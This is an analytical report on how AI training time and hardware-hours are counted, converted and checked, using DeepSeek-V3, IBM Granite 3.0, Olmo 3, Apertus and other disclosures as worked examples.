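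OpenAI Five is evidence for both sides. Surgery let OpenAI keep improving one model for ten months, and Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after each major change would have taken 40 months. But the patched model levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached with a fifth of the compute. Some improvements are easier to adopt during a run because they make the cluster more reliable without changing what the model has learned. For the last 20% of Beam's pre-training steps, Reflection AI relaunched the run with better failure detection and other fixes of this kind, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. A new network design is much harder to add halfway through. Developers can probably change some of their method during a run but not all of it, which would make the limit longer than Epoch AI's estimate.

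Hardware also improves in jumps. New chips come out every one to two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. Sevilla and colleagues reply that jumps would shift the best run length by a few months at most and would not change the main conclusion. The objection matters less for the 2025 version, where hardware accounts for only about a fifth of g. Removing hardware progress would raise the limit from 8.6 months to 10.9.

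*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written by a student in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested the theory on 95 real runs. The average run used a GPU design that was about two and a half years old, which is evidence against developers timing their runs to get the best hardware. The student also points out that chips keep their value after a run, so buying them late costs less than the theory assumes. Sevilla and colleagues concede that their model doesn't fit developers that rent a small share of a cloud's chips, who would do best to wait and then train briefly on many chips.

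This is strong evidence against the theory as a description of how developers decide. It is weaker evidence against the limit itself, because Epoch AI argues that companies far from the best length will lose to companies closer to it, whatever their reasons. The post also describes most of the limits as plausible. The longest run in the post lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded only the strictest of the theory's four limits, 5.4 months.

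But that result depends on how the student measured time. The post doesn't name the run, but it dates from 2019 and 4,320 hours is exactly 180 days, so the run is almost certainly OpenAI Five with the pauses taken out. Including the pauses, the run lasted 296 days, or 9.7 months, which would also have exceeded the next limit, 9.12 months, and come within about a week of the one after that.

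## Counting hardware-hours

Continuous time takes two dates, but hardware-hours take a record of every job. On most clusters the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, keeps one. It logs the type and number of chips for each job and the times at which the job started and ended. A developer can turn these logs into a figure in four steps:

1. List every job within the chosen scope, including jobs that crashed.
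2. Multiply the number of chips in each job by its length in hours. If a job changed size, treat each size as a separate job.
3. Add up the results for each type of chip separately.
4. Say whether the total includes idle reserved chips, failed jobs and repeated work, and give the hours for each where the logs show them.

For each type of chip, with n chips running for t hours in each job, the sum is:

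**H = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + n₃t₃ + …**

Two jobs use the same number of chip-hours whether they run together or a month apart, so overlap affects continuous time but not the hardware-hour count.

*DeepLoop* (2026), a research paper on a new model design, follows most of these steps on a small scale. The researchers trained 16 models on four or eight Nvidia H200s each and took the length of every run from its log. The runs lasted between 9 and 77 hours and used 3,734 H200-hours in total, which the paper rounds to 3,700. The paper separately reports about 7,000 hours for unpublished experiments, almost two thirds of the project's chip time.

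### Idle, failed and repeated hours

Nobody else can use a reserved chip, even when it is idle. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) gives both the used and the reserved time for five small training runs on H100s. In one run, each training step took 715 GPU-seconds of work but 809 of reserved time, 13% more. In the other four, the gap was between 1% and 8%. The paper bases its totals on reserved time, which is the better choice for a headline figure because cloud companies normally charge for it and the scheduler records it.

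A developer can instead report the hours its hardware was in use, if it says so. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), about a biology project carried out largely by AI agents, counts 2,020 GPU-hours of actual use. The researchers estimate that including some early jobs that had no central log would raise the total to 2,146. They also say they left out a warm-up period on a shared cluster. Few large developers describe the gaps in their records this clearly.

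Failed jobs can make a bigger difference. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train models that reason in Cantonese, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with the failed attempts. Whether the total should include those 775 hours depends on its scope, but the developer can only separate them out if it kept the logs.

Work repeated after a crash usually happens inside a job that eventually succeeds, so it stays in the total. For example, the 6,144 chips used for Reflection AI's Beam spent 20.2 days on pre-training, or about 3.0 million GB300-hours. Counting only the steps that survive in the final model would give 2.5 million. The 1.7 days that the cluster spent on someone else's work count toward Beam's continuous time but not its hardware-hours.

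### Why hours on different chips don't add up

A million A100-hours and a million H100-hours make two million GPU-hours, but the H100s can do more than three times as much arithmetic in their half. In its worked examples, the European Commission (2025) uses peak speeds of 300 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. Peak speeds like these convert hours on one chip into hours on another:

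**H100-equivalent hours = hours on the chip × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)**

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | One hour in H100-hours | What the conversion misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 | 0.30 | No 8-bit floating-point format |
| H800 | 989 | 1.00 | Slower links between chips |
| H100 | 989 | 1.00 | |
| H200 | 989 | 1.00 | Larger and faster memory |

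The two million hours above come to 1.3 million H100-equivalent hours. This figure is much more accurate than one that treats all the hours as equal, but it assumes every chip runs at the same fraction of its peak speed.

The H800 shows how this can go wrong. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. Chips that wait longer for data do less work per hour, so Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s. DeepSeek reached 39% by designing its model and software around the slow links, including by assigning as many as 20 of each chip's processing units to moving data. Meta reached about 40% on H100s with Llama 3.1, so an H800-hour and an H100-hour supplied nearly the same amount of arithmetic in these two runs. A developer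 with less careful software would have got less arithmetic from each H800-hour.

When a run mixes chips, the Commission's formula averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This works only if all the chips run for the same length of time. If a developer uses 1,000 A100s for 60 days and 1,000 H100s for the first 30, the run takes 2.16 million GPU-hours. Applying the average speed to all of those hours overstates the compute by 22%, because the slower A100s ran twice as long. The Commission also tells developers to split a run into periods with a constant number of chips, which fixes the error. Calculating the compute for each chip type separately gives the same result with less work.

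Uneven mixtures like this occur in practice. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 12,800 H200-hours and 63,360 H100-hours for Llama-SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages. There were 64 H200s and 128 H100s, so the H200s ran for 200 hours and the H100s for 495. Readers could not work out these times from a combined total of 76,160 GPU-hours. Developers should therefore publish the original hours for each type of chip alongside any converted total.

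### DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million hours

The best-known published count comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which prices each H800-hour at $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

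DeepSeek probably calculated its figure of 2,664,000 H800-hours for V3 by multiplying a measured speed by the number of tokens, not by adding up hours from job logs. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and says that each trillion took 180,000 H800-hours, which gives exactly that figure. Epoch AI reconstructed the total in the same way.

The speed is consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million H800-hours. But a speed measured while training is running leaves out crashes and restarts. At Meta's rate of one unexpected interruption per six chip-years, V3's pre-training would have had about 50. If each had taken 47 minutes, the average for Beam, they would have added about 80,000 H800-hours, or 3%. The error can't be much larger than 10%,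 because DeepSeek says pre-training took less than two months, and 60 days on the whole cluster is 2.95 million H800-hours.

### From hours to compute, energy and cost

Three formulas convert hardware-hours into other quantities:

**Training compute = hardware-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation**

**Energy = hardware-hours × power per chip × data-centre overhead**

**Cost = hardware-hours × hourly price**

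For V3's pre-training, the compute formula gives 2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 38.9%, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also reports 250 billion operations per token, which for 14.8 trillion tokens also gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This agreement is limited confirmation because the two estimates aren't independent. DeepSeek's utilisation figure matches what its operations per token and tokens per day imply.

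Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to get wrong. DeepSeek gives two values for the same run, 38.9% and 43.7%, which differ in how they count the operations in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. Using the higher value would raise the estimate of V3's compute to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both values are percentages of the 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format. Erben and colleagues put the 8-bit peak at about twice the 16-bit peak, so multiplying the 8-bit peak by 38.9% would roughly double the answer.

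Recomputation causes a similar problem, because it adds to the hardware-hours but doesn't count as training compute. If chips run at 40% of their peak and a quarter of their operations are recomputation, the formula should use a utilisation of 30%.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also accepts a rough estimate that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and ignores utilisation. For V3's pre-training, this would give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 2.6 and just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

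DeepSeek doesn't report V3's energy use, but we can estimate it if we assume that an H800 draws as much power as an H100 and that the figures used earlier for Grok 4 apply. Those figures are an average of 1.07 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other computing equipment, and a multiplier of 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The full 2.788 million hours would then use about 3.6 gigawatt-hours. The average power has to cover the same time as the hours, so if the hours include reserved time, the average should include chips that are waiting. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes them by measuring all the chips allocated to a run.

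The $2 is an assumed rental price, not a price DeepSeek paid. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

### How V3's training cost became the price of R1

DeepSeek's report says its figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. Some of that work was large, such as DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3. The figure also excludes salaries, because it is only chip-hours multiplied by a rental price.

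Many people nevertheless quoted the figure as the cost of R1. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Gavin Baker called this "wildly misleading" and pointed to the exclusions in DeepSeek's paper. The mistake persisted in a sample article in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on long-form writing by language models, which gives R1's training cost as about $5.58 million and compares it with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

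People who quote "about $6 million" as the cost of R1 name the wrong model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of R1's own 147,000 H800-hours at $294,000. Adding the whole of V3's training brings the total to $5.87 million, so "about $6 million" is roughly right for the final runs of R1 and V3 together. It is still wrong as the cost of the whole project. For instance, DeepSeek says it prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, but it gives no hours for them.

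Even the hours for R1's final stage are ambiguous. DeepSeek says that 512 chips took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". Its total includes 41,000 GPU-hours for this stage, which matches 80 hours, but four full days would give 49,000.

The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. It would be misleading to call that the cost of V3, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, a hedge fund, and both use them for trading, research and running finished models as well as for training. SemiAnalysis thought they had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That many chips could provide all of V3's reported hardware-hours in six days.

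One statement in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI research tools, gives V3's training as "2,788M" GPU-hours instead of 2.788 million, a thousandfold error. A human annotator marked the statement as right. An AI model marked it as wrong, but wrongly explained that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate that didn't appear in DeepSeek's paper. Writing "million" instead of "M" would make the unit error less likely.

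### How much goes to final runs

V3's figure leaves out experiments, and DeepSeek hasn't published how many hours they took. The best evidence of how much compute experiments usually use is Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million between October 2024 and September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each total with the models the company released in a window starting three months later, because a company pays for a model's chips before releasing the model.

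To price the final runs, they then estimated each model's training compute, divided it by peak speed and utilisation to get GPU-hours, and multiplied the hours by a rental price. Because utilisation, prices and some of the compute figures are uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

V3 wasn't in their sample, but its hours are public, so it can be used to test the method. At the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use, and a utilisation of 15% to 35%, V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP converts to between 1.9 and 4.5 million hours. DeepSeek's reported 2.66 million falls inside that range. The method therefore seems sound, but it can't give a precise figure for any one model.

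Several things could move the percentages:

- **Video models at MiniMax.** Denain and Wu put one of them, Hailuo 02, at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.
- **Z.ai's own hardware.** Z.ai's total covers computing services that it bought from others. Counting its own servers would raise its total spending and probably lower the share that went to final runs.
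- **Spending instead of operations.** Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

OpenAI's figure rests on press reports instead of company accounts. Epoch AI started from $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. If it had counted only $1 billion, final runs would have made up about 12% of the total. The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimated at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give 86 million H100-hours, and the high ends give 396 million.

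Three companies are too few to establish an industry average, and the data end in 2025. Anthropic has since published more about its compute, but not this ratio. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute and research done by AI used about 12%. A final run could fall outside both categories, so we can't calculate its share from these figures.

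### Reinforcement learning blurs the count

In pre-training, nearly all the chips calculate updates to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and software scores them before the chips update the weights. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to write new answers after each update, because the old ones came from an earlier version of the model.

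In reinforcement learning, writing the answers often takes most of the time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that this can use 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, writing answers took 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. That stage used more than five times the GPU-hours of the project's pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined, so a figure that counted only chips updating weights would leave out most of the project's GPU-hours.

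Some developers run the separate tasks on separate chips. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, two H100s trained a model on maths problems while a third ran a fixed model that scored the first model's output. The run took 18 GPU-hours, 12 of them on the training chips. The better total is 18, since the training couldn't have happened without the scores. The developer can list the 6 scoring hours on a separate line. The hours are harder to split when two tasks run on the same chip at once because, as Erben and colleagues point out, developers can't measure a chip's utilisation separately for each process.

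Chips also spend time waiting for the longest answers. The larger Cantonese model wrote about 3,700 tokens per answer on average, but some answers ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. Reserved hours include this waiting, as the figure for MiniMax's M1 model clearly does. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 258,048 H800-hours for M1's reinforcement learning, which is exactly 512 chips for 21 days of 24 hours. The figure is probably "three weeks" multiplied out rather than a precise measurement.

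All this makes the hours harder to convert into compute. A chip's speed at generating text depends mainly on how fast it can read its memory, so it achieves a much smaller share of its peak arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. A million H100-hours supply 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation and only 1.8 × 10²³ at 5%, so a developer should apply the compute formula to each stage separately. Converting between chips by peak speed is also least reliable here. An H200 can generate text faster than an H100 because its memory is faster, yet the conversion treats them as equal.

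Erben and colleagues would count the answers a model writes during its own reinforcement learning as training compute but would leave out reusable synthetic data, although the chips do much the same work in both cases. DeepSeek handled this well for R1 by listing training separately from the 5,000 hours it spent creating fine-tuning data.

### How often developers name their chips

These conversions are possible only if the developer says which chips it used. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for this information for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's description page, research paper and code for signs of a chip maker, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. If the signs were weak, a language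 model decided.

Of the 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia chips, and at least 40% showed no sign of any chip maker. The researchers compare this with Epoch AI's database, which lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some of those entries come from outside reports rather than the developers.

The audit probably makes disclosure look better than it is. Code that mentions CUDA can run on Nvidia chips, but that doesn't prove the developer trained the model on them. The software also searched for the chip's maker but not the exact chip or the hardware-hours, and "Nvidia" covers both the A100 and the H100, whose peak speeds differ by a factor of three. On the other hand, it didn't track every maker, so it may have recorded no disclosure for a few models whose developers named chips from a smaller company such as Cerebras.

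The largest frontier developers are no more open about their hardware than the developers of popular downloadable models. Ríos and colleagues found public reports linking both OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company says which chips trained which model. So if either published a single total of accelerator-hours, outsiders still couldn't convert it into compute.

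## Checking reported figures and comparing developers

When a developer publishes both continuous time and hardware-hours, readers can check them against each other by dividing the hardware-hours by the continuous time. The result is the average number of chips in use, which should roughly match the number the developer says it used. If it doesn't, the reported time and hardware-hours often cover different work.

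### The chip-count check

The EU's *Model Documentation Form* gives a sample answer for training time of 90 wall-clock days, 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days. Dividing the total of 600,000 chip-days by 90 gives an average of about 6,700 chips in use. If they all ran for the whole period, there were about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. These figures would be consistent with a reported cluster of 7,000 chips. If the developer reported 20,000, readers should ask how the others were used.

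Most developers report hours instead of chip-days, so the days need converting first:

**Average chip count = hardware-hours ÷ (days × 24)**

| Average compared with the stated chip count | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| About the same | The figures fit together, though both could still be wrong |
| Much lower | Pauses, fewer chips for part of the run, or days that cover more work than the hours |
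| Much higher | Hours that cover more work than the days, pauses left out of the days, or a mistake in the units |

The average number of chips in use is commonly below the cluster's total, and this is often harmless. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on half of its cluster for part of the run. An average above the total is more serious because a cluster can't use more chips than it has, so either the figures cover different work or one of them is wrong.

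Stanford CRFM's sample answers for the transparency index contradict each other. The duration sample implies an average of about 440 chips, but the hardware sample is 1,000 H100s. The compute sample, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 15 times what the 40,000 H100-days in the duration sample could supply at full speed. The samples only illustrate the format, but a company could earn all three points with real answers that contradict each other just as badly.

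### IBM's 120 days

IBM answered all the index's questions about time, hardware, energy and cost, so readers can check its figures in several ways, starting with which model they describe. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM's report under Granite 3.3, but the answers on time, compute and energy are for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model with about 8 billion parameters.

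IBM reports 120 days, 832,102 H100-hours and 768 H100s for this model. These don't fit together if all the chips ran throughout:

- 768 chips running for 120 days would supply 2.21 million hours (768 × 120 × 24).
- The reported hours are 38% of that.
- At full use, 768 chips would supply the reported hours in 45 days.
- Spread over 120 days, the reported hours average 289 chips.

There are several possible reasons:

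- **Pauses.** The run may have used all 768 chips for 45 days and stood still for the other 75.
- **Fewer chips at times.** For example, IBM could have used 768 chips for 20 days and about 190 for the other 100.
- **A wider scope for the days.** The 120 days may include post-training or testing that the hours leave out.

IBM's report does not settle which of these is right, but its other answers indicate that the 832,102 hours almost certainly cover pre-training alone. IBM puts the cost of the final pre-training run at $2 million, using a price of $2.25 per H100-hour. At that price, 832,102 hours cost $1.87 million, which rounds to $2 million. IBM lists another $2 million for post-training and its experiments.

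The figures for the whole model family agree with this. IBM used 7.7 million GPU-hours to develop the Granite 3.0 models and assigned 16% of its compute to pre-training, which makes 1.23 million hours. IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024) gives the hours for each of the four models, and they add up to the same number:

| Granite 3.0 model | H100-hours | Chips | Days at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
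| 8B | 832,102 | 768 | 45 |
| 2B | 192,030 | 256 | 31 |
| 3B-A800M | 133,308 | 256 | 22 |
| 1B-A400M | 71,171 | 128 | 23 |
| Total | 1,228,611 | | 121 |

The 120 days might instead cover all four models. By the figures in the last column, training them one after another would have taken about 121 days. The match could be a coincidence. IBM gives 120 days as the time for the 8B model, and its paper doesn't describe the runs as a sequence. The paper also gives chip counts of 128 and 256 for the two smallest models without saying which is which. Swapping them would raise the total to 131 days.

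The hours are therefore much better supported than the days. A careful reader could write that IBM used 832,102 H100-hours to pre-train Granite 3.0 8B and that it reported a training period of 120 days. Multiplying 120 days by 768 chips would overstate the hours by a factor of 2.7.

IBM's energy figure is easy to reproduce. It multiplies the hours by 0.7 kilowatts per chip and by 1.3 for cooling and other data-centre overhead:

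**832,102 × 0.7 × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kilowatt-hours, or 757 MWh**

This confirms IBM's multiplication but doesn't show whether the hours are right, because IBM calculated the energy from them. The formula also leaves out the power used by the rest of each server. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to include other computing equipment and then by 1.2 for the data centre. With those factors, and chips still drawing 700 watts, IBM's hours would come to about 1,200 MWh, so two developers with identical hours could report energy figures 60% apart.

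### The final run and the whole project

The 8B model's 832,102 hours are 11% of the 7.7 million that IBM used for the family. The four pre-training runs together took 16%. Finding the right data mixture took 37%, more than twice as much as pre-training, and searching for training settings took 17%.

Morrison and colleagues found a similar split for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final runs took 1.49 million H100-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. Development includes failed runs, searches for settings and tests of different data. The final runs' share, 18%, is within the 10% to 23% range that Denain and Wu estimated for three companies.

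IBM shared much of its research among several models and divided the shared costs in proportion to each model's pre-training hours, which gives the 8B model 68%. That share of all 7.7 million hours is 5.2 million hours, more than six times the figure for pre-training alone. Those hours would cost $11.7 million at IBM's price, or $10.1 million without the 14% of compute that IBM labels "miscellaneous". IBM reports a total of $10 million, so it probably left that category out.

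### When agreement proves little

Checking reported figures against each other is useful only if they come from separate records. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives GPT-4's training duration as 57 million A100-hours, which is a total of hardware-hours, not a duration. Dividing that total by the 95 days Epoch AI lists for the same model gives exactly 25,000 chips.

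The result is neat because the 57 million hours are an outside estimate, made by multiplying a duration by a number of chips. Dividing the hours by the days only reverses that multiplication, so it can't show whether the estimate is right.

The same paper could calculate GPU-hours this way for 131 models in Epoch AI's data, and it estimated them for another 103 from training compute and chip type. Together these are 26% of the models, so most of the others have no GPU-hours figure to check.

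A planned or estimated duration can also be mistaken for a measured one. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, gives around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run of its 70-billion-parameter model, excluding failures, downtime and some other overheads. It also gives 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which would be 8.8 million GPU-hours. The 90 days are an estimate of how long training would realistically take once the system was set up, not the continuous time of the actual run.

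The reported energy figure for Apertus, 5 gigawatt-hours, also rests on the estimate of 8.8 million hours, at 560 watts per chip. At the same power, the 6 million logged hours come to 3.4 gigawatt-hours. Dividing the reported 5 gigawatt-hours by the logged hours gives about 830 watts per chip, well above the 660-watt limit set for the chips. An impossible result like this is a good sign that the two figures cover different things.

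### What rounding hides

The EU form, like the transparency index, accepts training times rounded to one significant figure. How much this hides depends on the first digit:

| Reported | Shortest true time | Longest true time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10¹ days | 85 days | Just under 95 days |
| 1 × 10² days | 95 days | Just under 150 days |
| 2 × 10² days | 150 days | Just under 250 days |

If developers round training time to one significant figure, two that both report "1 × 10² days" could have trained for 95 and 149 days, the second more than 50% longer than the first. Training times of 94 and 95 days would be reported as "9 × 10¹" and "1 × 10²", although they differ by only one day.

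Rounding affects the chip-count check twice, because readers divide one rounded number by another. The lowest possible average number of chips is the lowest possible hardware-hours divided by the longest possible time, and the highest is the highest possible hardware-hours divided by the shortest possible time. The EU form's sample answer could mean about 5,300 to 8,200 chips. In the worst case, with "1 × 10⁶ hours" and "1 × 10² days", the range is 264 to 658 chips.

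The check still catches large mismatches when figures are rounded. If IBM had rounded its figures to 100 days, 800,000 hours and 800 chips, the average number of chips in use could be anywhere from 208 to 373. Even 373 is less than half of 750, the lowest chip count that rounds to 800. But rounding could easily hide a month-long pause in a run. Developers have the exact dates in their logs, so they have little reason to round.

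### How to compare two developers

Comparing developers takes four steps:

1. Match the scope. Find a set of stages for which both developers' figures are known, and add or remove stages until the figures cover the same work.
2. Match the chip type. If the chips differ, convert the hours by peak speed and treat the result as approximate.
3. Compare both measures, continuous time and hardware-hours, after running the chip-count check on each developer's figures.
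4. If the scope or the chip type is unknown and could change the answer, decline to compare and say what is missing.

Suppose developer A trains a model for 120 days, tests it for another 60 and reports only the training time. Developer B reports 150 days, including 60 days of testing after training.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | 120 days | 150 days |
| Training only | 120 days | 90 days |
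| Training and testing | 180 days | 150 days |

The reported figures make B look 30 days slower, but B was 30 days faster on either definition. Both figures are true, and they mislead only when compared, because they use different definitions.

If B had not disclosed its testing time, readers could still compare A's total of 180 days with B's 150, because they need only one scope that both developers' figures can fit. If A had not disclosed its testing time either, there would be no such scope, and the right response would be to decline to compare them.

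If B started its 60 days of testing before training ended, its training lasted more than 90 days. With 15 days of overlap, training would have lasted 105 days, still less than A's 120. With more than 30 days of overlap, B would have trained for longer than A, although its total would still be shorter. Start and end dates for each stage would show how long the two overlapped, if at all.

B may also have used more chip time than A, even though its training was a month shorter. If A trained on 4,000 H100s and B on 8,000, A used 11.5 million H100-hours and B used 17.3 million, or about 50% more.

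### Comparisons that survive a mismatch

When two developers' figures differ in scope, the order is still clear if the developer that counts more work has the smaller figure, because removing the extra work could only widen the gap. In the example above, B counted more work and had the larger figure, so the order was in doubt.

IBM's Granite 3.0 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 are similar in size, and both were trained on H100s. IBM's figure of 832,102 chip-hours covers pre-training. Morrison and colleagues give 246,513 chip-hours for the Olmo model's shared base, including pre-training, two further training stages and a round of fine-tuning. Olmo's figure covers more work but is about 30% of IBM's, so Olmo's pre-training used fewer chip-hours. These figures don't show which model took longer in calendar time.

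Scope matters more when two models share most of their training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 comes in a "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which answers more directly:

| Work counted | Think (H100-hours) | Instruct (H100-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate post-training only | 96,561 | 7,128 | 13.5 |
| The same, plus the shared base | 1,217,473 | 1,128,040 | 1.08 |

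The first row is more useful to someone deciding which version to train from an existing base. The second better shows the total chip time behind each model. Both ratios are correct, but a headline saying Think took "13 times as much training" would mislead unless it added "after the shared base".

Chip type can distort the same project's totals. The researchers generated synthetic data on AMD's MI250X chips, using almost 4.9 million GPU-hours. They report these hours separately and warn that they aren't directly comparable with H100-hours, but their summary table also adds the two for a total of about 13.2 million GPU-hours. Each MI250X contains two processors, which the researchers counted as separate GPUs. Counting each MI250X as one GPU would halve the AMD hours to about 2.4 million for the same work.

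### Applying the procedure to recent disclosures

Writer reports that Palmyra X5 took about four weeks and 340,000 GPU-hours on 512 chips. These figures are consistent, since the time and GPU-hours imply an average of 506 chips. Writer's four weeks cover both pre-training and fine-tuning, whereas IBM's pre-training of Granite 3.0 8B alone must have taken at least 45 days if it never used more than 768 chips. Writer's training time is therefore shorter even though it covers more stages. Writer also reported fewer chip-hours, and converting them to H100-hours could only lower its total, because some of its chips may have been slower A100s.

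The first problem is the reported compute. Writer reports twice as much as IBM's 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP but less than half the GPU-hours, which works out to five times as much computation per GPU-hour. IBM's chips ran at about 19% of their peak speed, a little below the usual range, while Writer's would have had to run at almost 100%.

Writer's reported costs are also inconsistent with its other figures. Stanford CRFM records about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Dividing the $6 million by 340,000 hours gives almost $18 an hour, eight times the market price IBM assumed, so the money probably paid for far more than the final run. But Writer's compute figure that includes experiments implies roughly 8.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $19 million at IBM's price. The reported figures support the conclusion that Writer's run was shorter, but not that Writer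 trains more efficiently than IBM, because the efficiency they imply isn't believable.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced **Kimi K3.1 Pro** in October 2026. Franzen (2026) describes it in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) that Moonshot did no new pre-training and released the model 99 days after K3.

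Moonshot released its strongest model 99 days after K3, but that gap is not the time the model took to build. Post-training may have begun before K3 came out, or weeks afterwards, and some of the 99 days probably went to testing. The figure also leaves out all of K3's pre-training. It is therefore not comparable with IBM's 120 days or Writer's four weeks, which are training times. A fair comparison would need the dates of the post-training run, its chip-hours and the same figures for K3.

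Moonshot rounded K3.1 Pro's size up to the "3-trillion" class, which could suggest that it was larger than K3. Huxiu points out that both have 2.8 trillion parameters.

**Apertus 1.5**, an update to the Swiss models, also builds on an existing base, and its developers describe the scope much more clearly. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report about 2 million logged GPU-hours, excluding post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle reserved chips, and an allocation of 9 million for the whole project. The smaller figure covers the logged training, and the larger one is a rough guide to the whole project, though some of the allocated hours may not have been used.

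Neither figure includes the original pre-training. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion new tokens, after 15 trillion for version 1.0. The main run for version 1.0 took around 6 million GPU-hours, three times the logged hours for the update. Anyone comparing Apertus 1.5 with a model trained from scratch should add the earlier run and state that the total includes it.

Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, an open-weights model, on 1 December with benchmark scores, speeds and prices. On one set of software tasks, Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 per task. Those figures describe how the finished model performs and can't be converted into days of training or chip-hours. Amazon's charts also include Beam, a model from Reflection AI, which did publish detailed training figures. Readers can compare the two models' scores, but not how long they took to build, because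 they don't have the same details for Ergo.

### A model disclosure statement

A good statement lets readers run the chip-count check, change the scope and compare the result with another developer's. It should give the dates and hours for each stage, the type of chip and a list of what the totals leave out. It should also explain any difference between the average chip count and the cluster's size, so that readers don't have to guess, as they do with IBM's 120 days.

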